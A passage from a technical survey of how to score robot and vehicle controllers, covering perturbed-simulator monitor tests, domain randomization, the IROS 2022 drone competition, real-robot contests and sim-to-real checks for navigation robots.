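Some assumptions are harder to check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that not every verified property can be monitored directly at run time. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a vehicle that detects worse visibility must also determine how it affects safe driving. The simplest response is to stop, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air and a car should not stop in a fast lane. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues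 (2021), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead use a monitor that allows a temporary loss of long-term safety as long as the car is safe in the short term. A fallback controller uses that time to steer the car back to a state that is safe in the long term. They tested this approach in a racing simulator.

### Scoring a monitor in a perturbed simulator

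In a perturbed simulator, the scorer changes the grip, so the exact time of the change is known, unlike on a real road. The scorer can then easily count missed mismatches and false alarms and measure the delay before each alarm.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built a benchmark on this principle. A simulated robot or vehicle starts under normal conditions, then at a random moment the wind rises, gravity changes, an engine loses power or a sensor fails. They avoided faults that make the machine crash almost immediately, because a crash is trivial to detect. A test of whether the controller survives should include such faults.

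Some mismatches are much harder to detect than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors reliably found corrupted sensor readings, but they had much more trouble with delayed readings and with changes in how the lander responded to commands. The brake delay that the cart's designers left out is one of these harder faults. The study also compared each detector's output after a fault with its output at the same moment of a normal flight. Otherwise, a detector whose output rises during every landing would appear to have detected the fault.

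A developer can always shorten the delay by making the monitor more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) fixes a tolerable rate of false alarms and then looks for the shortest delay. The tolerable rate per check is very low. If the cart's monitor makes ten checks a second and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the cart will stop for no reason about every 17 minutes.

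Whether the alarm came in time matters more than the delay in seconds. To check this, a scorer can save the simulator's state at every step, then rerun the episode from each saved state with the fallback triggered. The last step from which the fallback succeeds is the deadline for the alarm. If no step after the fault begins qualifies, even an instant alarm would have been too late, and the developer needs a wider safety margin or a better fallback. If the machine would have stayed safe without any fallback, missing the mismatch did no harm in that episode, though it may in another.

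A controller that detects a mismatch and stops safely should score better than one that crashes. Its developer claimed only that it would be safe until the alarm, and that claim held. The developer can also use the alarm to find roughly when and where the model failed, without a crash. A crash with no alarm means that both the model and the monitor failed. The contest's designers have to choose how many points to deduct for a stop, but they must deduct some, or a controller that stops in every episode would get a perfect score. The scorer should therefore mix in unperturbed episodes without revealing which they are, and count needless stops there. The simulation should also continue for a while after each stop, in case something hits the stationary car.

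## Domain randomization in training and in testing

A scorer who randomly picks a new level of grip for every episode is using domain randomization, which developers mostly use in training. A controller trained in thousands of slightly different simulators is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. But if the developer trained the controller on the same ranges that the scorer tests on, a good score is little evidence of how it will perform outside them.

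### How the technique works

The developer first chooses which simulator parameters to vary and sets a range for each. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a value for each parameter and normally keeps it until the episode ends. It adjusts the policy to raise the average reward over many such episodes. In symbols, the policy π should maximise

E_μ[ E(R | π, μ) ],

where μ is the set of drawn parameters and R is the total reward in an episode. The inner average is over runs in one drawn world, and the outer one is over worlds. Unlike the proof for every drone mass from 0.75 to 1.25 kg, a high average promises nothing about any particular world in the range.

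In early work on images, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated pictures with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions. They hoped that after enough variety, a real photograph would look like one more variation. This largely worked, with an average error of about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated training pictures.

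Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied the idea to the physics of a task in which a robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5) and the height of the table (from 73 to 77 cm). Most of these stayed fixed during an episode, but the sensor noise and the time between commands changed at every step.

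Peng and colleagues' best network succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the physical arm, while one trained without randomization failed all ten of its trials. The two parameters that mattered most were the time between commands and sensor noise, which a developer who randomized only masses and friction would have missed. When they retrained the best network with a fixed time between commands, its success rate on the arm fell to 29%. It fell to 25% without sensor noise, 48% with fixed puck friction and 64% with fixed masses. Each of these four figures comes from only 12 to 27 trials, but the largest drops are too big to be luck.

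### A randomized policy with a statistical certificate

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) combined randomized training with a statistical check and then ran the policies on hardware. They used a pole-balancing cart with four state variables and a four-rotor drone with twelve. Each policy was a neural network that turned the machine's current state into a command 50 times a second.

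A scenario in this study is a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The program drew starting states evenly from a region around the target state. The team trained one version of each policy without noise and another with random errors of 5% in the sensor readings and 1% in the motor commands. The machine's mass, friction and motor strength did not vary.

Training starts from a small set of scenarios. The program tries random changes to the network's weights and shifts the weights towards the changes that do best in the hardest of these scenarios. Once the policy is safe in all of them, the program tests it on new random scenarios. If the policy fails in any of these, the program adds them to the training set and resumes training. If the policy passes, the program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process, stopping when it cannot find a policy that passes for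 a larger region.

A policy passes if testing shows with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios, where failing means breaking a safety limit or earning less than the promised reward. By the same reasoning as for the cart's 300 stops, 459 successes in a row would be enough. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which introduced the method, requires well over 1,000. The extra runs are useful because the program, like the Robotarium team, checks many candidates, and a bad one could pass by luck. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios would succeed in 1,000 in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts.

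Both versions passed for both machines. The final regions were 6 times (cart) and 224 times (drone) as large as those in which a linear controller was mathematically certified as safe. If these figures compare volumes, the regions grew by about the same proportion along each axis, since lengthening every axis by 57% multiplies the volume by about 6 in the cart's four dimensions and by about 224 in the drone's twelve.

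The team trained four rival policies by reinforcement learning with domain randomization, and all four failed the check. In the smaller regions, they broke a safety limit in 3% to 14% of scenarios on the cart and 5% to 48% on the drone. The comparison is not quite fair, because the new method trained on failures from the same distribution that the check used. It also ran on up to 1,000 processor cores for 1.5 to 32 hours, while the rivals ran on one core for 4 to 10 hours.

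On the physical cart, the version trained with noise settled in under two seconds from all three starting positions, even with a powerful fan blowing. The version trained without noise took about 14 seconds or more of each 20-second run to settle. Both versions also flew the drone around a course of waypoints with the fan on, which the certified linear controller failed to do. These results suggest that even simple noise in training helps a lot, though there were too few physical runs to confirm a failure rate of 1%.

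Policies from the first stage of training, before the region grew, did worse, although they had passed the same check for the smaller region. The cart policy trained without noise could not stabilise the pole, and neither drone policy completed the course in the drone manufacturer's Gazebo model. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for hardware. One possible reason is that each new waypoint in effect gives the drone a new starting state, which may lie outside a small region. But the final policies also had more training, which may explain some of the difference.

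*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, gives a reason to doubt this indicator. It compared plain networks with networks that only correct a fixed linear controller. For the drone at 50 commands a second, the correcting type passed the check at all five network sizes and the plain type at three. The correcting type also had larger verified regions on average and flew better in the manufacturer's Gazebo model. But on the physical drone, it crashed at both 50 and 100 commands a second, while the plain type completed the course.

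Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which they had designed from an approximate model of the drone. The noise in training was a poor substitute for persistent modelling errors, such as a weak rotor, because it was independent at every step and partly cancelled out, like the random errors in the Robotarium simulations. The sensor noise was a percentage of the reading, so it shrank to zero as the reading did, and the policies were never trained with a sensor that is always slightly off. Drawing the mass and rotor strength once per episode, as Peng and colleagues did with masses and friction, would have tested the policies against persistent errors.

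### A controller trained on one poor model

Without randomization, the choice of training model matters a great deal. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small network twice to balance a pole on a cart, once on a detailed model of their laboratory machine and once on a linear approximation that left out friction and rotational energy.

Both controllers balanced the pole in simulation. On the physical machine, the controller from the linear model dropped the pole or ran off the track in three of five runs, and shook constantly in the other two. The one from the detailed model kept the pole upright and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees.

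Running the first controller in the detailed model could have warned of this, but only with enough different starting states. In Xu and Tran's sample run, it balanced the pole there too, with the cart only slightly outside its 20 cm limit. When they tried about 81,000 starting states, the controller succeeded from 33% of them in its own linear model but only 20% in the detailed one, where the other controller succeeded from 57%. The percentages mean little on their own, because the team picked many of the starting states near earlier successes and included very high speeds. But the comparison is fair because every test used the same starting states.

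Randomizing the linear model's masses and lengths might have produced a more robust controller, but it could not have varied friction, because the equations had no term for it. Friction also seemed unimportant beforehand, since the parameters that the linear model left out had little effect on the motion with the motor off. With the controllers running, the cart's friction ranked fifth of twelve parameters by influence for the controller from the linear model, and ninth for the other controller. Xu and Tran think this friction may be one of the main reasons for the failures. A scorer therefore can't choose what to vary by studying the machine alone, since a parameter that hardly affects one entrant's controller may cause another's to fail.

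### Average and worst-case scores

A scorer who uses domain randomization as a test has to combine the results from many drawn worlds into one score, and the obvious choice, the average, can hide serious failures. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci ran their check on 25 policies from a public collection for simulated walking robots, and 19 failed in an unaltered simulator. In the later study with the cart and drone, the four rival policies reached similar average rewards by the end of training, but in the check each had at least one cart run with a reward below 12, while the new method's policies never fell below 445.

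*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same pattern when disturbances affect a simulated robot's commands. A method that did not account for the disturbances performed well on average but extremely badly in the worst case.

Some benchmarks therefore score the worst case. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six simulated control tasks with set parameter ranges for training and evaluation. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) reports the worst and average scores over a grid of parameter values.

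The worst result in a random sample depends on the size of the sample. The conservative warehouse cart, which has a declared range of 3 to 5, crashes at full speed only if the braking rate is below 2.79. If the scorer draws rates between 2.5 and 5, about 12% of draws cause a crash, and a test with 20 draws has an 8% chance of finding no crash. A grid that includes 2.5 always finds one. But the original cart, which crashes in 45% of draws, also has a crash as its worst result, so the worst result doesn't distinguish the two carts. The scorer also needs the share of failures and a record of where they happened.

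Grids are impractical for more than a few parameters. Just three values for each of Peng and colleagues' 95 parameters would give about 10⁴⁵ combinations. Random draws don't solve this, because they hardly ever make many parameters extreme at once. The scorer can instead search for bad combinations. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the errors in a simulated walking robot's sensor readings. This reduced the robot's score more than random errors from the same range did. Such a search is good at finding counterexamples, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

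### Test ranges that match, overlap or exceed the training ranges

If training and testing use the same parameter ranges, the test score is a new estimate of the average that training maximised. A high score shows that training worked and that the policy did not just memorise particular draws, but not that the ranges include the real machine's parameters.

Peng and colleagues' results show how much such a score can miss. They trained four kinds of network and tested each on fresh draws from the ranges they had used for randomized training:

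| Network | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, learned memory | 91% | 89% of 28 trials |
| Randomized training, last eight steps as input | 87% | 70% of 20 trials |
| Randomized training, no memory | 83% | 67% of 12 trials |
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% of 10 trials |

The first three were close in simulation but much further apart on the arm, although with so few trials some of that difference could be luck. The result for the last network is clearer. If each trial on the arm were like a fresh draw from the random worlds, a policy that succeeds in half of them would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. But all ten trials used the same arm, with the same masses and delays, and the policy may have been unable to handle that one world, so a score averaged over many worlds gives little assurance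 about a single machine.

The choice of test range can also change the score by itself. These are the figures for the conservative cart at full speed:

| Braking rates in the test | Relation to the declared range of 3 to 5 | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | Same | 0% |
| 2.5 to 5 | Wider | 12% |
| 2.5 to 4 | Partly overlapping | 19% |
| 2 to 3 | Outside | 79% |

None of these crashes contradicts the developer's proof, because they all happen at rates below 3, outside the declared range. A scorer should therefore report results inside and outside that range separately. Crashes outside it show how quickly safety deteriorates there and whether the developer should have declared a wider range.

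When a simulator has many randomized parameters, widening their ranges even slightly makes most test worlds new. If the scorer widens each of 95 ranges by 2%, only about 15% of draws fall inside all the original ranges. Most of the rest are only just outside, so a developer could truthfully claim that a controller passed in mostly unseen worlds even though it faced almost nothing new. How far the test worlds fall outside the training ranges, and on which parameters, is more informative than the share of new worlds.

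*Robust Gymnasium* lets researchers test policies under disturbances that were absent from training. It offers more than 60 tasks and can disturb the policy's observations, its commands or the environment itself, either in both training and testing or only in testing. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or commands of a simulated running robot. Scores fell quickly as the noise increased, and they fell faster when the noise was added only in testing. Training with disturbances did not always lower scores, though, since a safe-learning method called PCRPO scored higher with disturbances than without them.

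Tests far outside the training ranges may include worlds that no controller could handle. For example, no policy can keep a drone in the air if its rotors can't lift its weight. To find these cases, the scorer can run a reference controller that is given the drawn parameters. If the reference controller also fails, the entrant's failure may not be evidence of an error in its world model. The same choice of ranges arises in the drone competition in the next section, which has randomized levels.

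### Cautious policies and adaptive policies

A controller can pass a randomized test either by following one rule cautious enough to work in every world, as the conservative cart does, or by identifying during the run which world it is in and adapting. An adaptive cart might brake gently at the start of each episode, measure the braking rate and use it to decide where to brake later.

With rates from 3 to 5, neither cart crashes, so counting crashes can't distinguish them. The adaptive cart always stops 20 cm from the wall, while the cautious one stops up to 1.27 m away. A score that rewarded stopping close to the wall would favour the adaptive cart, but a cautious cart could make up the difference by driving faster between stops.

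Under other conditions, one cart stops safely and the other crashes. If the rate is 2.7 throughout the run, the adaptive cart measures it and stops in time, but the cautious cart hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. If the rate is 5 when the adaptive cart measures it, but the cart then reaches a wet patch where the rate is 3, it starts braking only 1.8 m from the wall and hits it at about 2.3 m/s, while the cautious cart stops safely. A test that keeps each world fixed for a whole episode would never reveal this weakness. A proof for the adaptive cart would also have to cover the measurement, including any error in it.

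Theoretical results support the use of adaptive policies. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) models the simulator as a set of possible worlds and assumes that the real one is among them. It compares the policy with the best average reward over the set with the best policy for the real world. Over a run of H steps, the difference in total reward can in general be as large as H. But if the set is finite, or smooth in a certain sense, the difference grows only about as fast as the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. To achieve this, the policy needs memory, because it has to recognise which world it is in from what has happened so far.

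Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to safety. The real world must be in the set, which is what a held-out simulator is meant to check. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other in a limited average time. A crashed drone can't get back into the air, so the theory does not cover crashes. Chen and colleagues prove that without the second assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H. An adaptive policy can recover from a few bad steps while it is still learning about its world, as long as none of them is fatal.

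It can be hard to tell whether a policy with memory is adapting. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed its friction, and their best network still succeeded in 91% of trials. The network may have adapted to the change, or it may have learned one way of pushing that works for nearly all of the wide range of friction it trained on. Memory can also help by averaging out sensor noise, without identifying anything about the world. The cart and drone policies of Curcio, Cao and Caccamo cannot adapt in this way, because they have no memory and each command depends only on the current state.

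A scorer can check whether a policy adapts by looking at its behaviour as well as its final score. The scorer can start several runs from the same state with different braking rates and see whether the cart's braking point changes with the rate. The scorer can also erase the policy's memory halfway through a run. An adaptive policy should then do worse until it has identified the world again, though a policy that uses its memory only to filter noise might also do worse briefly. A third test is to change a parameter during a run, as when the cart reaches the wet patch, and measure how long the policy takes to adjust and whether it stays safe while it does.

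## A drone competition with randomized levels and a real flight test

The Safe Robot Learning Competition at IROS 2022, a large robotics conference, scored controllers in increasingly randomized simulations and then on a real drone. None of the entries was formally verified, so the results don't test any proof. The competition is still relevant for its format and because the team that led on the two hardest simulated levels came last of the top three on the real drone.

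*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to fly a palm-sized quadrotor through several gates in order, avoid the obstacles between them and hover at a target. Each team's program ran on a laptop on the ground. It read the drone's position and attitude, and sent a new reference position, velocity and acceleration 30 times a second. Every team used the same onboard controller to turn these references into rotor speeds. The program had only a rough position for each gate until the drone came within 45 cm of it.

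### Five stages and what the entrants knew

The competition had four simulated levels and a real flight test. On level 0, the organizers gave the program exact information about the drone and the course. Level 1 randomized the drone's mass and inertia, and level 2 also randomized the positions of the gates and obstacles. Both levels kept the same random values in every episode, so participants could practise in the exact world in which their program would be scored. Level 3 drew new values for every episode. The last stage used a real drone and gates, and the organizers still gave the program inexact gate positions.

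In the simulated levels, only the random draws were secret. Under the draft rules, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition*, every program received the nominal mass and gate positions, the equations of the drone's motion, and the probability distribution of every random error and disturbance. The organizers would pick the random seed at the time of the competition. If there was no clear winner, they would add gates and widen the distributions by 50%.

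Teams used this knowledge. The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) team wrote a program that recognised which level it was on and loaded settings for it, including a speed limit of 4 m/s on level 0 and 2 m/s on level 3. H2, a team of three engineers from Singapore, chose conventional path planning partly because the uncertainty was well defined. A high score on these levels therefore shows how well a team handled errors it had been told to expect.

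The competition page, Dynamic Systems Lab's *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition*, describes two planned hardware scenarios, one similar to the simulations and a harder one with new kinds of obstacles and disturbances. The published results include only one hardware stage.

### Points and rankings

Thirty-six teams registered and nine reached the final phase. At each stage, a run counted only if the drone touched nothing and broke no other constraint. The organizers ranked the teams that managed this by their flight time in the last episode, and gave the top three 20, 10 and 5 points for safety and performance. A second ranking gave the same points for efficiency, measured as total flight time over all episodes plus the time the program spent learning. These are the points of the three teams on the podium, the third of which was Ekuflie, from the Argentine software company Ekumen:

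| Safety and performance | USTC | Ekuflie | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0: perfect knowledge | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Level 1: random mass and inertia | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Level 2: random gates and obstacles too | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Level 3: new values every episode | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Real drone | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| Efficiency points, all stages | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Final score | 85 | 115 | 150 |

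Ekuflie was first on the two hardest simulated levels and last on the real drone. H2 was last on the two easiest levels and first on the real drone. H2 also won the competition with the lowest total for safety and performance, because it was the most efficient team at every stage. (In a survey afterwards, one participant complained that the efficiency score penalised time spent learning.)

The two easy levels produced identical rankings, and so did the two hard ones. This is unsurprising because levels 2 and 3 are the same kind of test for a program that learns nothing between episodes. The five stages therefore provide about three separate pieces of evidence.

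All three teams completed the real course safely, since only teams that did so could earn efficiency points there. The reversal was therefore in speed, and scoring only safety would have left them tied on hardware.

### An error in timing

Ekuflie's program solved an optimization problem at every step, which takes a lot of computing. It predicted the drone's motion some way ahead, searched for the commands that would make the most progress along the path without straying from it, and sent the first of those commands. The simulator paused the drone while the program worked, so every command arrived on time however long it took to find, whereas a real drone keeps flying during the computation.

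According to Teetaert and colleagues, Ekuflie did badly on the real drone because the simulation had not limited its computing time, and in flight its controller fell back on a more cautious method. The team had built in a slow path-following controller for when the optimizer failed to find a solution. The team itself was more tentative about the cause. It thought the control loop had probably run below its intended rate, and blamed radio delays as well as computing, but said the causes needed more investigation.

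Even short delays matter at these speeds. At 2 m/s, the drone reaches a gate 0.225 seconds after learning its exact position, which leaves time for six or seven commands. If each command took 0.1 seconds to compute, only two would fit, each based on a position 20 cm behind the drone's actual one.

USTC had a similar problem. Its drone took 11.6 to 12.5 seconds on levels 2 and 3 but 15.9 seconds in the real flight test. In a later article, *Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the organizers explain that USTC's controller could not run in real time and lagged a few seconds behind the simulated version.

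H2's program needed very little computing because it planned with polynomials whose coefficients come from simple formulas. It also slowed its schedule whenever the drone fell behind the planned position. This probably helped too, because it works whatever the cause of the lag, including causes the team had not thought of.

Randomizing the mass and the gates could not have exposed the timing error, however wide the ranges, because computing time had no effect on the simulated drone. Peng and colleagues did randomize the time between commands for their puck-pushing arm, and that interval was one of the two parameters that mattered most.

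The organizers had most of the information they needed to predict the problem. Their software measured how long each program spent on learning and optimization and issued warnings, and they used the same laptop for the simulations and the flights. They could have delayed each simulated command by the time the program took to compute it.

They had also checked the simulator against reality beforehand by flying seven test controllers 30 times each, and the real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than 5 cm on average. For the three finalists, the smallest typical error was about 29 cm. The figures may not be directly comparable, since a drone that flies the right path late has a large position error at each moment but no path error. Still, test controllers that need very little computation would not reveal a problem that affects slow controllers. To learn how far to trust a simulator,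 a scorer should check it with the entrants' own controllers.

### What three teams can show

The reversal is weak statistical evidence. A random hardware ranking of these three teams would put H2 first and Ekuflie last one time in six. Each ranking used a single episode, which a controller that crashes in one run out of ten will usually complete. Points also depend only on rank, so a team that loses by a tenth of a second gets the same 10 points as one that loses by ten seconds.

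The timing explanation has stronger support, because the organizers blamed computing time for the trouble that both Ekuflie and USTC had on the real drone, and Ekuflie itself suspected delays. However, in ten repeated flights, Ekuflie took about 21 seconds but had the smallest position error of the three teams relative to its simulated runs. If the simulated drone had finished in 10 or 11 seconds, as it did in the team's own tests of level 3, the two drones would have been far apart for much of the flight, so the simulated runs in this comparison must have been slow too. Perhaps the team had chosen cautious settings for the hardware, in which case the fallback in flight explains only part of the lost time.

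The organizers tested the finalists' programs on the hardware from October 16 to 22, and the final code was due on October 23. The teams could have revised their programs after seeing them fly, so the real drone may not have been fully held out.

In other contests, the team that leads in simulation sometimes loses the physical final. In the BARN Challenge, a wheeled robot drives through tight obstacle courses, first in simulation and then at a conference. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022) reports that Temple University led the teams in the simulated round, followed by the University of Texas and the University of Virginia. In the physical final, Texas won, Virginia came second and Temple third, according to George Mason University's *ICRA 2025 BARN Challenge*. The 2023 report, which has the same title as the 2022 one, notes that Temple concentrated on the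 sim-to-real gap that year and scored lower in simulation than before. In 2024, the team that led in simulation also won the physical final, according to that year's report.

### Contests scored on physical robots

Organizers can avoid relying on an inaccurate simulator by taking the final scores from hardware alone. *Real Robot Challenge* (Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2021) describes two such contests, held in 2020 and 2021. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems hosts eight robots of the same design, which use three fingers to move small objects. Teams qualified in simulation, then submitted code over the internet to run on a randomly chosen robot. For the final scores, every team's code ran on several robots with the same set of goals, which makes it harder to win by fitting a controller to the quirks of one machine. Slow computation also counts against a team without any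 special rule.

In 2020, the organizers changed the object halfway through, from a 65 mm cube to a thin block 80 mm long. The same team won both phases, and its total penalty rose by only 12%. The second-place team fell to sixth, and its penalty doubled. The scores do not show whether its method depended on the cube's shape or the team put less work into the second phase. Every team had time to practise with the new object, so this was not a surprise test.

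The teams made thousands of submissions, which used about 250 hours of robot time, and received the recorded data from each one. The robots thus became part of the development process, as Gazebo did when the designers of the wheeled robot measured its errors there. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes the next edition, which had stricter rules. Teams could train only on supplied recordings, and the organizers ran the control loop themselves. After each submission, a team saw its score, some statistics and a video, but no sensor data. Teams still submitted 1,660 jobs, and a score alone helps a developer choose between two versions of a controller.

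A contest on hardware can still reward the wrong behaviour. The 2021 score added up how close the cube was to its target over the whole run. The winning controller, trained by reinforcement learning, moved fast and often dropped the cube but recovered quickly, and it beat a slower runner-up that rarely dropped it. Dropping a cube does little harm, but accepting more drops for more speed would be unacceptable if each drop stood for a collision.

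### Later contests with hidden changes

The 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge came closer to a test with hidden perturbations. Teams developed their controllers in an idealised simulator but were scored in a modified one, where the arm's dynamics differed, air currents disturbed the puck and the tracking system sometimes lost it (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024, *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*). Teams could run their code in the modified simulator only once a day and download the resulting data, which limited how closely they could fit that simulator.

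Liu and colleagues then added each change to the ideal simulator separately. Errors in the model of the arm made little difference, because the arm's feedback controller corrected for them. Lost tracking and the disturbed puck caused most of the loss in performance. A scorer who varied only the arm's dynamics would have concluded that the controllers were robust.

The air hockey rules also penalized any program that took longer than 0.02 seconds per step. The drone competition had no such limit. The penalty did not make the simulation's timing realistic, however. On the real robots, sensing, computing and moving together added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, or two control steps, which the simulator did not include. The top three teams all did considerably worse on the real robots, and needed so much help and tuning that the organizers left the hardware results out of the scores. Liu and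 colleagues nevertheless write that their modified simulator closely predicts results on real robots, but two recorded games between hand-tuned controllers are not enough to support that.

The drone competition continued as a university class. In Toronto in 2023, all eight student teams completed the real course, but the drone sometimes crashed on fast trajectories that had worked in simulation, and Teetaert and colleagues noticed that the sim-to-real gap grew as students tried to fly faster. Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Crazyflow*, a paper on a new simulator for the same family of drones. When the drone flew a circle in 9 seconds, its real position differed from the simulated one by 18 mm. At 3.5 seconds per lap, the difference was 60 mm. An older simulator's error rose from 47 to 122 mm. A simulator is therefore less accurate for an entrant that flies fast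 than for one that flies slowly, even with the same drone and course.

A course at the Technical University of Munich still uses the five-stage format. Under the current rules, described in LSY Drone Racing's *Overview*, level 3 randomizes the whole track, and the final evaluation covers levels 2 and 3 and the real drone. The organizers said after 2022 that they would strictly limit computing time, but the table of levels still lists only the drone's physical properties, the gates and obstacles, and the track as varying. An ungraded online leaderboard ranks each team by its fastest entry with a success rate of at least 50%, according to LSY Drone Racing's *Online Competition*, so a controller that crashes in almost half its runs can rank first.

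### What a contest for verified controllers would need

The rules did not ask teams to state their assumptions, so if Ekuflie's drone had hit a gate, nobody could have said which one was wrong. In a contest for verified controllers, each team would submit its program, world model and proof, along with a guarantee and the declared range of conditions under which it holds. For example, a team might guarantee that its drone will touch nothing if its mass is within 10% of nominal, every gate is within 15 cm of its expected position, and every command takes effect within 50 milliseconds. The organizers would have to freeze all of this before the first hardware flight, so that no team could adjust its range to fit the result.

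Existing proof methods can handle the time limit, since the proofs for the water tank and Autoware both assume a maximum time between control decisions. A proof for the drone would also have to cover the supplied onboard controller, because the team's commands reach the rotors only through it.

On the real drone, the organizers would need to measure every quantity that has a declared range. They can weigh the drone, locate the gates with the motion-capture system, and record when each measurement arrives and when the resulting command takes effect. If the drone crashes and the log shows a delay of 80 milliseconds, outside the declared range, the proof did not cover that flight and the team's assumption about timing was wrong. If the drone crashes with every measured quantity in range, either the world model left something out or the program that flew was not the one the team verified. This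 would be the most valuable result, because it would reveal an error that nobody had anticipated.

One scored episode per level would be far too few. Supporting a claim that at most 1% of flights will fail takes about 300 flights without a failure, as with the cart's 300 stops. Most of those flights would have to be simulated, with each command delayed by the program's measured computing time and a realistic radio delay. The real flights, which will always be few, can then be used mainly to check the simulator.

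The ranking by flight time would also need to change. A proof that allows for longer delays usually requires the drone to fly more slowly near the gates, so a team that declared a realistic delay could lose to one that assumed no delay.

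## Checking the scoring simulator: navigation robots and driving tests

A scoring simulator is also a model, so a scorer needs a reason to trust it more than the world model. The main reason is that it can be more detailed, because nobody has to prove anything about it. A verifier has to account for every possible run of the world model, which limits how much detail that model can contain. For the racing car, a proof that included one corridor's reflections took about 1,000 days of processor time. A scoring simulator only has to run, so it can include reflections, brake delays and computing time with little extra processing.

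The detail helps only if it is roughly right. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. A simulator that is more forgiving than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while a harsher one produces false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults that exist only in the simulator. False confidence is the worse problem in a contest for verified controllers, because people can check whether a crash is a false alarm but don't investigate a run that passes.

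### Navigation robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether results in Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots, predict results on a real robot. They trained nine navigation models in Habitat for the task from its earlier public challenge, in which a simulated robot had to find its way to a given point in an unfamiliar building. They then scanned a 6.5 by 10 m room into the simulator, with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, and ran each model on the same trips in the real and simulated rooms. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

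A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal. A second score also measured efficiency by comparing the length of the robot's path with the shortest possible path. For each score, the team calculated the correlation between the nine models' simulated and real results. A correlation of 1 means that the simulated and real results, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

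With the challenge's settings, the correlation was 0.60 for efficiency and only 0.18 for success. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. When the models were ranked by efficiency, nine of the 36 pairs were in the opposite order on the robot.

Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. The efficiency score then counted only the straight line between the start and end of the slide, even if that line passed through the wall. Some models had learned to cut corners this way during training. The real robot has a bump sensor that stops it on contact, so the shortcuts failed in reality.

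Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of motor noise. The best combination, no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation to 0.875 for efficiency and 0.844 for success, and reduced the number of reversed pairs from nine to five. The model that did best on the robot already ranked first under the challenge's settings, but only by 0.81 to 0.80. Without sliding, it led by 0.70 to 0.64.

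These correlations probably overstate how well the tuned simulator predicts performance on the robot, because the team used the same nine models to choose the settings and to measure the improvement. Nine models is also a small sample. Even without tuning, a measured correlation of 0.875 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.97. The correction also went too far for at least one model, whose efficiency was 0.80 in simulation with sliding, 0.44 in simulation without it, and 0.58 on the robot.

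A high correlation between simulated and real results is also less useful for judging safety than for ranking controllers. If a simulator showed half of every controller's real failure rate, the correlation would be 1, yet a controller that seemed to meet a 1% limit could fail 2% of the time in reality. Correlation is informative only when the controllers' results differ. If every verified controller passes nearly every simulated run, as most of the navigation models did, the few remaining differences may be mostly chance.

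### The same pedestrian in two industrial simulators

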